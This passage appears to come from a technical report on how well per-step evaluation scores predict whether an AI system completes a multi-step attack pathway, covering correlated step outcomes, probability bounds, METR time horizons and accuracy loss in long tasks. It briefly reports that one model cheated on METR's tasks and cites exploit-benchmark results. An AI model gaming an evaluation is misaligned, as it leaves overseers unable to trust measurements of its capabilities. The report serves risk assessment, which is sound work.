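For two steps, the size of the error has an exact formula. Let X be 1 if the first step succeeds and 0 if it fails, and define Y the same way for the second step. Their averages, a and b, are the step probabilities. XY equals 1 only when both steps succeed, so the average of XY is the probability that both succeed.

The covariance of X and Y is the average of (X − a)(Y − b). It is positive when the steps tend to succeed and fail together. Multiplying out the brackets gives

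covariance = average of XY − b × average of X − a × average of Y + ab

The averages of X and Y are a and b, so the last three terms add up to −ab. Rearranging,

P(both steps succeed) = ab + covariance

The true value is therefore above the product when the covariance is positive and below it when negative. For steps 4 and 5 of the running example, the product of the averages is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Both steps succeed on 0.765 of easy targets and 0.045 of hard ones, which averages 0.405, so the covariance is 0.405 − 0.30 = 0.105.

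*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss, so each succeeds half the time. Both succeed on half of all attempts if they both need heads, but never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

Positively correlated errors can make complete success more likely than independent errors would. If two steps each fail in 20 runs out of 100, independent failures leave 64 runs with no failures, whereas failures that always coincide leave 80. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes ways to measure reliability on long tasks, mistakenly argues in an appendix that positive correlation makes complete success less likely. It correctly notes that correlated errors make the number of failed steps vary more from run to run, but greater variation can mean more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many.

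With three or more steps, correlations between pairs do not determine how often the whole pathway succeeds. Suppose steps 1 and 2 are independent and each succeeds half the time, and step 3 succeeds exactly when the other two have the same outcome. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, yet all three succeed together a quarter of the time, twice the 0.125 obtained by multiplying their success rates. If step 3 instead succeeds exactly when the other two have different outcomes, all three never succeed together.

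A stronger condition settles the direction for any number of steps. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1967), in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, call a set of variables associated if

covariance of f and g ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g of the variables that never decrease when any of the variables increases (and for which the covariance exists). Their interest came from reliability engineering.

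To apply the definition to a pathway, let the variables be the step outcomes, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let f be 1 if the first k − 1 steps all succeed and 0 otherwise, and let g be the outcome of step k. Neither can fall when a step changes from failure to success, so their covariance is at least zero. The formula for two steps then gives

P(first k steps succeed) ≥ P(first k − 1 steps succeed) × P(Sk)

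Using this for k = 2, then 3, and so on up to n gives

P(all n steps succeed) ≥ P(S1) × P(S2) × … × P(Sn)

A simple model of an attack can satisfy the association condition. Independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that never decrease as those variables increase. Suppose that each step's outcome depends on the target's weakness, the actor's skill and luck at that step, and that these vary independently. If an increase in any of them never turns a success into a failure, the step outcomes are associated, so multiplying the steps' success probabilities cannot overestimate the chance that the whole pathway succeeds.

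The theorem gives only the direction of the error, not its size. Its conditions hold both in the easy-and-hard example, where the product is about half the true value, and when all the steps are independent, where the product is exact. They fail if a quality that helps at one step hurts at another. For example, an actor who works fast and noisily may gain access more often but be caught more often afterwards.

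### When the product is too high

When steps share a fixed budget of time, money or attempts, spending more on one leaves less for the others, which can make the product too high. Suppose an actor has ten hours for two steps and spends eight on one and two on the other, with each step equally likely to get the eight. A step succeeds with probability 0.9 if it gets eight hours and 0.3 if it gets two. Each step then succeeds 60% of the time, so the product is 0.36, but the true probability of completing both is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, whichever step gets more time.

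Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables* (1983), developed a theory of dependence in which high values of some variables tend to go with low values of others. Their examples include sampling without replacement and the counts that result from distributing a fixed number of items among categories. The independent product is an upper bound on the pathway probability when the steps' shares of a budget are negatively associated, each step depends on its own share and on independent luck, and a larger share never hurts.

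Testing steps separately can exaggerate success further by giving each step the full budget of tries. Suppose a pathway has ten steps, and each try at a step succeeds half the time. With 20 tries per step, each step will almost certainly succeed, so the product of their success rates is close to 100%. But an actor with 20 tries for the whole pathway needs ten of them to succeed, which happens 59% of the time. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on why AI agents need predictable environments, notes that response times, costs and rate limits keep retry budgets small in practice, and that a budget shared across a chain leaves fewer retries per step as the chain gets longer.

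The product can also be too high because defenders may detect the attack. Each successful step gives them more to notice, and once alerted they can close accounts, isolate machines or watch more closely. If half of the successful intrusions trigger an alert, and an alert halves the success rate at step 4, the average rate at that step falls by a quarter. With independent steps, the pathway probability would fall from 0.194 to 0.146. A test of step 4 on an undisturbed network would show none of this reduction.

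Real pathways can combine both kinds of dependence. If the same alerts cut step 4's success rate by a quarter on both easy and hard targets, the pathway probability in the mixed example falls from 0.373 to 0.280. That is still well above the independent product, and the alerts would have to cut the rate by nearly half to cancel the effect of shared difficulty. The sizes of both effects in practice have to be measured, because variation in target difficulty alone does not establish that the product underestimates the pathway probability.

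### Evidence for a general skill

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations between many test scores.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data came from the same leaderboard operator, so the agreement is weaker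 evidence than it seems. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study of a different leaderboard in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

Some skills are less closely connected. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the benchmarks were positively correlated, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. The paper's main factor analysis covered just 19 models, so this figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, a coding step and a step that needs specialist knowledge may have little skill in common. Zhu also found that, with the best-fitting statistical methods, several factors predicted a model's score on a missing benchmark better than one overall index did.

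The general factor does not extend to whether a model will help with a harmful request. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found weak or negative correlations between capability tests and safety tests. Even among safety tests, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three factors were needed to describe eight benchmarks, and that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance. This matters for step scores measured with a model's safeguards on, because those scores reflect both what the model can do and what it refuses to do.

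### Why correlation across models is not correlation within attempts

A correlation between step scores across models does not by itself make the independent product wrong for any one model. Suppose a weak model succeeds at each of two steps 20% of the time and a strong model succeeds at each 80% of the time. The step scores are perfectly correlated across the two models. If each model's steps are independent from attempt to attempt, the weak model still completes both steps 4% of the time and the strong one 64%, as multiplying predicts. The product is wrong only for someone who doesn't know which model is in use. If both are equally likely, that person would multiply the two average scores of 50% to get 25%, but the correct figure is 34%, the average of 4% and 64%.

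Much of the correlation across models also comes from release date, which doesn't vary between one model's attempts. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the dominant factor, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

Psychologists have looked for the same difference in people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues asked 101 young adults to do nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 days each. People who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, but this general factor was much weaker in each person's changes from day to day. After removing slow trends such as improvement with practice, the researchers used the correlations between people to predict each person's daily score on a test from their other scores that day.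 For almost all the tests, these predictions were no better than the person's own average.

The study tested people, who are only an analogy for AI systems. The participants repeated the same kinds of test throughout, so the study has no equivalent of easy and hard targets. A model's step outcomes can be correlated because targets differ in difficulty, even if its random variation between runs is completely independent.

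Factor analyses are more useful for judging uncertainty about skill. If an evaluator has underestimated a model at step 4, the strong correlations across models suggest that the estimate for step 5 is probably also too low. The evaluator should treat the errors in the step probabilities as correlated, as in the example with a strong and a weak system.

### Evidence from repeated runs

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI systems on software tasks and usually runs each system on the same task several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks. If a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human professional, and its runs were otherwise independent, all of its runs on a task should have ended the same way in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%.

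Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a given system. Suppose a system solves half of all one-hour tasks. If it had a 50% chance on each task, two runs on the same task would agree half the time. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, two runs would agree every time. METR's data lie somewhere between these patterns, so another try at a failed task is less likely to succeed than the system's average success rate suggests. The same variation in difficulty explains the column for repeated attempts on one target.

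METR's data record only whether each whole task succeeded, so the result does not show that the steps within a task depend on each other. If every run of a task fails, the task may be hard throughout, or it may contain one step the system can never do. Multiplying the step averages underestimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds only in the first case. If tasks differ at just one step, as in the version of the running example where the groups differed only at step 5, repeated runs agree more often than expected, but the product is still exact.

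Nguyen and Fithian also included a shared difficulty for related tasks in one of their models, because tasks from the same family tend to behave alike. This is closer to how steps are related, but the tasks in a family are separate problems, and none begins where another ended. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows more generally that whole-task results can reveal little about what happens inside a task, even with repeated runs. Recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint provides the missing information, including whether a step becomes harder in a longer task.

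### Evidence from several outcomes in one run

Tests that measure several outcomes in the same run bear more directly on the question. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) asks AI agents to improve researchers' code and compares the result with the original on several measures, such as speed and accuracy. Its statistical model gives each run a single effect that raises or lowers the agent's chances on every measure. A run one standard deviation above average had about 7.7 times an average run's odds of beating the original on any given measure. If the overall chance of beating the original were 0.5 on each of two measures, an effect of that size would make the chance of beating it on both about 0.35, compared with a product of 0.25.

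However, each agent ran each task only once, so the effect combines luck in that run with how well the task suited the agent. The measures also describe one finished piece of work rather than successive steps. One coding mistake can ruin all of them at once, so they may be more strongly correlated than the steps of an intrusion.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected jobs on simulated web services, and also on the jobs one at a time. On nine full-length chains, leaving out two that no model completed, multiplying the separate success rates predicted a success rate of 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. The researchers calculated the expected rate separately for each model and each simulated service, so the gap doesn't come from mixing strong models with weak ones.

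Some of the gap arises because the graders checked only the final result and the earlier results on which later work depended, so a model could pass without doing every job whose score went into the product. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early jobs on a service tends to handle the later ones, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gap this explains. The chains clearly varied in difficulty. Models completed two of the nine in only 4% and 18% of runs, and the other seven in about 92% of runs overall, so hardly any chain had a success rate near the 74.4% average.

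Evaluators could separate the sources of dependence by testing two steps on the same targets in two ways. They would first run the steps separately, several times on each target, starting the later step from the state that success at the earlier one would leave. Multiplying the two success rates for each target and averaging the products shows the effect of shared difficulty. For steps 4 and 5 of the running example, this would give about 0.405, compared with 0.30 from multiplying the overall averages. They would then run both steps in sequence. If the rate at which both succeeded were 0.45, the increase of 0.045 over the separate runs would come from what step 4 leaves behind or from luck that lasts through the run.

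## Does a step keep its success rate inside a longer task?

Language models often fail more at a step inside a longer task than when evaluators test it alone. When this happens, scores from isolated steps overestimate how well a model will do those steps in a single run of the whole pathway. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which models did the same steps in both a short task and a long one. METR's results, the best-known data on long tasks, record only how each run ended, so they can't be used to determine whether a step keeps its success rate.

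### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which predicted success is 80%. Both measure task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

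Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation of why success falls with length. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for every minute a task would take a person. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, which equals its 50% horizon, T50:

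P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success probability, because the agent has to get through two equally risky halves. Ord's model in effect multiplies the success probabilities of equal, independent steps. A stretch of work has the same chance of success whether it is the whole task or comes late in a long one, so scores from isolated steps would apply unchanged inside longer tasks.

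The model also fixes the ratio between the two horizons. The 80% horizon, T80, is the length at which 0.5^(T80 / T50) equals 0.8. Taking logarithms gives

T80 / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

An agent with an 80% chance of completing each stretch has a 0.8³ = 0.51 chance of completing three in a row. By the same formula, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

METR had estimated horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 within the margin of error. The half-life curve also fitted the data roughly as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

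### Later measurements

Newer models are further from the predicted ratio. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
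| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |
| Constant hazard | | | 0.32 |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. But all six ratios are below 0.32, so these agents fail at short tasks more often than their half-lives predict.

Some of the shortfall comes from the curve that METR fits, which METR (2026) examined in a note on its modelling choices. The curve is

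P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Setting the probability to 0.8 shows that the ratio of the horizons is (1/4)^(1/β). The curve predicts almost certain success at very short tasks, so a few surprising failures there force a shallow slope, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. As a check, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio therefore more than doubled, to above 0.22. Errors in the human times probably distort the two horizons in the same directions.

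Estimates of long horizons are even less reliable. METR warns that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. METR could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

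### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard rate stays constant during the task if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, κ was about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no different.

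The ratio of the two horizons on this curve is 0.322^(1/κ). When κ is 0.6, the ratio is 0.15, close to several of the measured ratios. Doubling a task's length from the 50% horizon then reduces success to 35%, compared with 25% when κ is 1, and halving the length raises it to 63%, compared with 71%.

Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been convincing, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. If hazards do decline during a run, an agent that has completed the early steps is more likely to get through the next stretch than it was to get through an equally long stretch at the start. Multiplying the steps' success rates without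 accounting for this would underestimate the success rate of the whole task.

Hamilton was more cautious about the result. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and METR's curve for another seven. The two curves nearly agree at moderate success rates but diverge at high ones, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Hamilton also points out that longer tasks in the data tend to be harder, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of length and difficulty.

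### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A footnote in Ord's 2025 paper had already given another reason the hazard might appear to decline. Some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, and averaging over them makes the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. An agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time, and each hour of a hard one 50% of the time.

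| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Fall in the average for the extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 hours | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 3 hours | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 19% |
| 4 hours | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 16% |

The hazard stays at 10% an hour on easy tasks and 50% an hour on hard ones, but it appears to fall from 30% to 16% when the two are averaged. This is because most of the successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks, just as most attempts that reached step 5 in the previous section were on easy targets. The 80% horizon of the average curve is 0.27 times its 50% horizon, although each kind of task has Ord's ratio of 0.32.

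METR found through repeated runs that its tasks do vary in this way. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time and never solved another third.

Human time is also an uneven scale for AI difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard rate per human minute would look low between 2 and 30 minutes even if the agent's reliability stayed the same throughout a run.

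### What success-by-length curves leave open

Zhao worked out how much the curves can reveal about what happens inside a task. In the model, each task has its own difficulty Z, which multiplies the hazard throughout, and the hazard changes with progress according to a shape k:

P(success on a task of difficulty Z and length t) = exp(−Z × (t / s)^k)

The constant s sets the time scale, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Within a single task, the hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The same rule applies to κ, which describes the average over tasks.

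Zhao proves that a suitable mix of difficulties can produce a Weibull curve with shape κ from any k that is at least κ, but not from a smaller k. Hamilton's estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore only lower limits on k, and the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. METR's curve has the same limitation, with β in place of κ. It is compatible with a constant hazard on every task whenever β is at most 1, which is true when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. All six models in the table of horizons meet this condition.

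Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If two runs are independent, they both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z × (t / s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t / s)^k)

The right side is the chance that one run succeeds at an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Requiring two successes instead of one therefore divides the 50% horizon by 2 if the hazard is constant, by 3.2 if k is 0.6, and by 1.4 if k is 2. An analyst can compare the two horizons and solve for k.

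When Zhao did this with METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For nine of the ten leading models in the newer task suite, the standard analysis put k above 1, which suggests a rising hazard. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a k of about 1.9. But when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, the evidence was not clear for any of the ten. Unnoticed dependence between runs could also push k upwards.

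Reading k as a description of what happens during a run also requires assuming that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so the assumption is hard to check with its data.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. Two explanations could produce the 40%. The agent may still get through the first 24 steps of the longer task 80% of the time and, when it does, complete the rest 50% of the time. Or the longer task may reduce its success on the first 24 steps to 50%, and when it gets through them, it completes the rest 80% of the time. Testing the first half in isolation would give an accurate success rate under the first explanation but a much too high one under the second.

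Zhao proves that no statistical method can determine from final outcomes alone whether short tasks behave like the beginnings of longer ones, provided each problem's success rate falls or stays level as its length grows. Under that condition, a single survival curve can always pass through the observed rates. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires checkpoint results from tasks that begin in the same way.

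### The same steps at two lengths

Zhao then tested the assumption in four experiments, writing down the plan for each before seeing its results. The model started with a number, multiplied it by the first entry in one list, added the first entry in another, and repeated this with the following entries. It had to report every result. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so the shared steps were identical. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried 100 problems eight times at each length.

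It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87.1%) when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 (71.6%) when the task had 48. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 problems, higher for 17 and unchanged for 18. If length made no difference, the gap on each problem would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of an average gap this large would be below 1 in 10,000.

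The effect appeared on new problems and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, pilot settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Test of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
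| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the first six steps of the 24-step and 48-step tasks, but it later did worse on the longer task. In runs that were still correct after step 18, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the 24-step task and 13.4% in the 48-step task.

The second half of the 48-step task went worse than the first. Under Ord's rule, the chance of completing 48 steps should be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the pilot, the share of runs that were right through step 48 was 49.5 percentage points lower than the square of the share that were right through step 24. This comparison uses only the 48-step task, so it does not depend on the prefix assumption.

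To find the cause, Zhao varied the length of the lists separately from the number of results requested. On Qwen3-8B, longer lists reduced accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, even when the model had to report only those steps. The total fall was smaller, at 9.5 points, apparently because an extra instruction in some prompts helped slightly. Asking for more results made little difference. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt, far fewer than the model can handle. The model also wrote longer reasoning when the lists were longer, so the experiment cannot show whether it had more trouble finding the right entry or made more mistakes because it wrote more.

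On gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the shared steps fell by 31.5 points. Longer lists accounted for 16.9 of those points, and asking for more results accounted for 11.4. Some runs on the longest task gave no readable answer and counted as failures. If all of those runs had got the shared steps right, accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points.

Qwen3-8B regained its accuracy when Zhao gave it the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. Its failure rate in each group of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as on the first 24 steps of a short task, so the later steps were no harder in themselves. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, and either change could explain the improvement. In practice, restarting this way helps only if someone can supply a correct intermediate result.

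### Unrelated questions in one prompt

A longer prompt can reduce accuracy even when its parts are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several independent questions from the same dataset into one prompt and graded each answer separately. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and seven open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families. The eight datasets covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning.

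The main test used only questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked alone, and combined 3, 6, 10 or, on most datasets, 20 of them in one prompt. Accuracy fell on six of the eight datasets, and the questions in the other two need little reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when given ten difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark together. If the answers are independent, 93% accuracy on each question means that all ten are correct only 48% of the time. Multiplying the near-perfect scores from isolated questions would have predicted success almost every time.

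Li and colleagues also grouped questions six at a time without first selecting the ones that models could answer. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by an average of 10.5 points across the eight models. Claude Opus 5 lost 0.9 points, and a distilled model with 7 billion parameters lost 25.5, falling from 49.1% to 23.6%. The open models lost an average of 5.7 points on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and 7.5 on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge benchmark.

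The researchers attribute the losses to models reasoning less about each question when several share a prompt. In the open models, the number of reasoning tokens per question fell to roughly k^(−0.54) of its usual level when k questions shared a prompt, so ten questions would each get about 29% of the reasoning they would get alone. The proportional cut was about the same for every question, which left enough reasoning for easy questions but too little for those that normally needed a lot. Accuracy fell in a similar pattern when the researchers forced a model to stop reasoning early on single questions, which supports this explanation. Nearly all responses stayed within the models' length limits, so running out of space does not explain the losses.

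A given model tended to fail the same questions whenever it had to answer them in a group. The correlation between a question's losses at different group sizes was 0.81 within a model but only 0.24 between models. Evaluators therefore cannot safely use one model's results to correct another's step scores.

Rationing does not fully explain Zhao's results. When the chain doubled in length, Qwen3-8B wrote more for each step, averaging 195 tokens instead of 144. In a version where each calculation was independent and written out in full, it wrote slightly less for each step in the longer task, as Li and colleagues would predict, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, from almost perfect.

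### Which way isolated scores err

In these experiments, isolated scores are too high for steps that a model has to complete in one long run. Shared difficulty causes the opposite error, and the two can cancel. In the example with easy and hard targets, the pathway probability was 0.373 and the independent product was 0.194. If working inside a longer task reduced success at each of the last four steps by 15% on both kinds of target, the pathway probability would drop to 0.195. The independent product would then be almost exactly right, but only because the two errors happened to be about the same size.

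A 15% reduction at each step is plausible for a small model. In Zhao's pilot, accuracy on the shared steps fell by 18% of its original level. With a 7% reduction, similar to the loss for Claude Opus 5 with ten questions, the pathway probability would be 0.28, still well above the independent product.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a real pathway. Almost all the models were small and open, and the one leading model lost less than most of them. The tasks were arithmetic and exam questions, with no tools and no outside feedback, whereas an agent working on a computer often learns at once that something has failed and can try again. The questions in Li and colleagues' prompts were also unrelated, but on a real pathway earlier answers can help with later ones, which may raise success at later steps. In Wan and colleagues' tests on simulated web services, models completed long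 chains more often than their scores on the separate steps predicted.

A step's success rate also depends on how the system divides its work. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent should hand difficult steps to helper agents that start with an empty context. In such a system, isolated scores may be close to the rates in a real attempt, provided each helper receives correct results from the steps before it. If a system instead keeps everything in one growing record, evaluators can check whether isolated scores hold by running the first two or three steps both alone and as the opening of the full pathway. In the full version, they should give the system the whole assignment, because in Zhao's experiments the longer prompt caused much of the drop in performance before the model reached the extra steps.

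## When does the weakest step decide the outcome?

A pathway that needs every listed step cannot succeed more often than its hardest step. The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest step probability as the estimate, therefore gives an upper limit. The true pathway probability is close to that limit if one step is far harder than the rest, or if any attempt that passes the hardest step would also pass the others.

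### The Fréchet bounds

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out how widely the chance that several events all happen can range when nobody knows how the events are related. For n steps with probabilities p1 to pn,

max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − n + 1) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ lowest of p1, …, pn

The upper bound holds because every attempt that completes the pathway has also succeeded at the hardest step. The lower bound comes from counting failures. In 100 attempts, the five steps of the running example fail 10, 10, 20, 40 and 50 times, for 130 failures in all. If these overlap as little as possible, every attempt has at least one failure and none completes the pathway. With the most overlap, they all fall within the 50 attempts that fail at step 5, and the other 50 attempts succeed. The step averages alone therefore allow any pathway probability from 0 to 0.5.

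The floor is more useful when the steps are reliable. Five steps at 0.95 produce a total of 25 step failures in 100 attempts, so the pathway probability must lie between 0.75 and 0.95. Evaluators can also raise the floor if they have reason to think the step outcomes are associated, in the sense Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined, because the pathway probability then cannot be lower than the independent product. For the running example, this narrows the range to 0.194–0.5. The version with easy and hard targets is near the middle, at 0.373.

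The ceiling applies only to a single attempt on a target drawn from the group the evaluators had in mind. In the earlier example, actors who could pick out easy targets or try three fresh ones succeeded about three-quarters of the time. The ceiling also fails if actors can bypass the hardest step, or if the test of that step left out something that helps in a real attempt, such as information gathered earlier. Evaluators need to check these points before ruling out a pathway because of one low score.

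### One step far harder than the rest

The chain rule works in any order, so an analyst can start with the hardest step:

P(all steps succeed) = P(hardest step succeeds) × P(all the others succeed | hardest step succeeds)

The weakest-link rule sets the second factor to 1. In the example with easy and hard targets, that factor was about 0.75, because the pathway probability was 0.373 and the first factor was 0.5.

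The second factor is close to 1 when the other steps rarely fail. Suppose four steps each succeed 99% of the time and the fifth succeeds 20% of the time. The four easy steps can spoil at most 4 attempts in 100, so the pathway probability is between 0.16 and 0.20, however the steps are related.

Some AI systems have done well on the early steps of a task and poorly on the later ones. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It graded each attempt on five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the program. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the code and triggered crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the top tier, and only on one flaw. Almost all of these models' failures were due to the difficulty of the later tiers.

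Each tier of the ladder depends on the one below, so a top-tier result already reflects all the earlier steps, unlike a score from a separate step test. A model might do better at the last stage if evaluators supplied everything it needed from the earlier ones. The bottleneck also depended on the model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41 flaws under the same turn limit. Evaluators who had identified the bottleneck in the public models would have needed to check it again for the next model.

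### Steps on a single scale

The weakest-link rule is also exact when the steps form a Guttman scale, which means that success at a harder step guarantees success at every easier one. The table shows how 100 attempts at the running example would turn out.

| Attempts | Steps that succeed |
|---|---|
| 50 | All five |
| 10 | 1 to 4 |
| 20 | 1 to 3 |
| 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 10 | None |

Each step succeeds at its usual average rate, but only 5 of the 32 possible combinations of success and failure occur. Every attempt that succeeds at step 5 succeeds at the whole pathway, so the pathway's probability of success is the same as step 5's, 0.5.

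Ordering the steps by difficulty is not enough to produce this pattern. The simplest one-scale model in psychology, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If a system's ability is known, an analyst can choose five difficulties that reproduce the averages in the running example exactly. The model treats the outcomes as independent once ability and difficulty are fixed, so it predicts a pathway probability of 0.194. The weakest-link figure of 0.5 requires a much sharper scale, on which an attempt almost always succeeds at steps below its level and almost always fails at steps above it.

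### Do AI abilities fit one scale?

Some benchmark-based risk models rely on a similar ordering. Murray and colleagues rank tasks by difficulty and assume that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The evidence on this assumption mostly comes from comparing different models, so it helps in judging whether a model that passes the hardest step can be expected to pass the rest. It is less useful for judging whether a single model's successes on different steps tend to fall in the same attempts.

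A single scale of agent ability and task difficulty does capture much of the pattern of successes and failures. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the Rasch model to 497 AI agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Given one successful attempt and one failed attempt, the fitted model ranked the success as more likely 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% when every task was assigned the same difficulty. The 93.7% was measured on the outcomes used to fit the model, so it would probably be lower on new ones. Even with a ranking this good, there can still be many cases in which an agent solves a hard task and fails an easy one.

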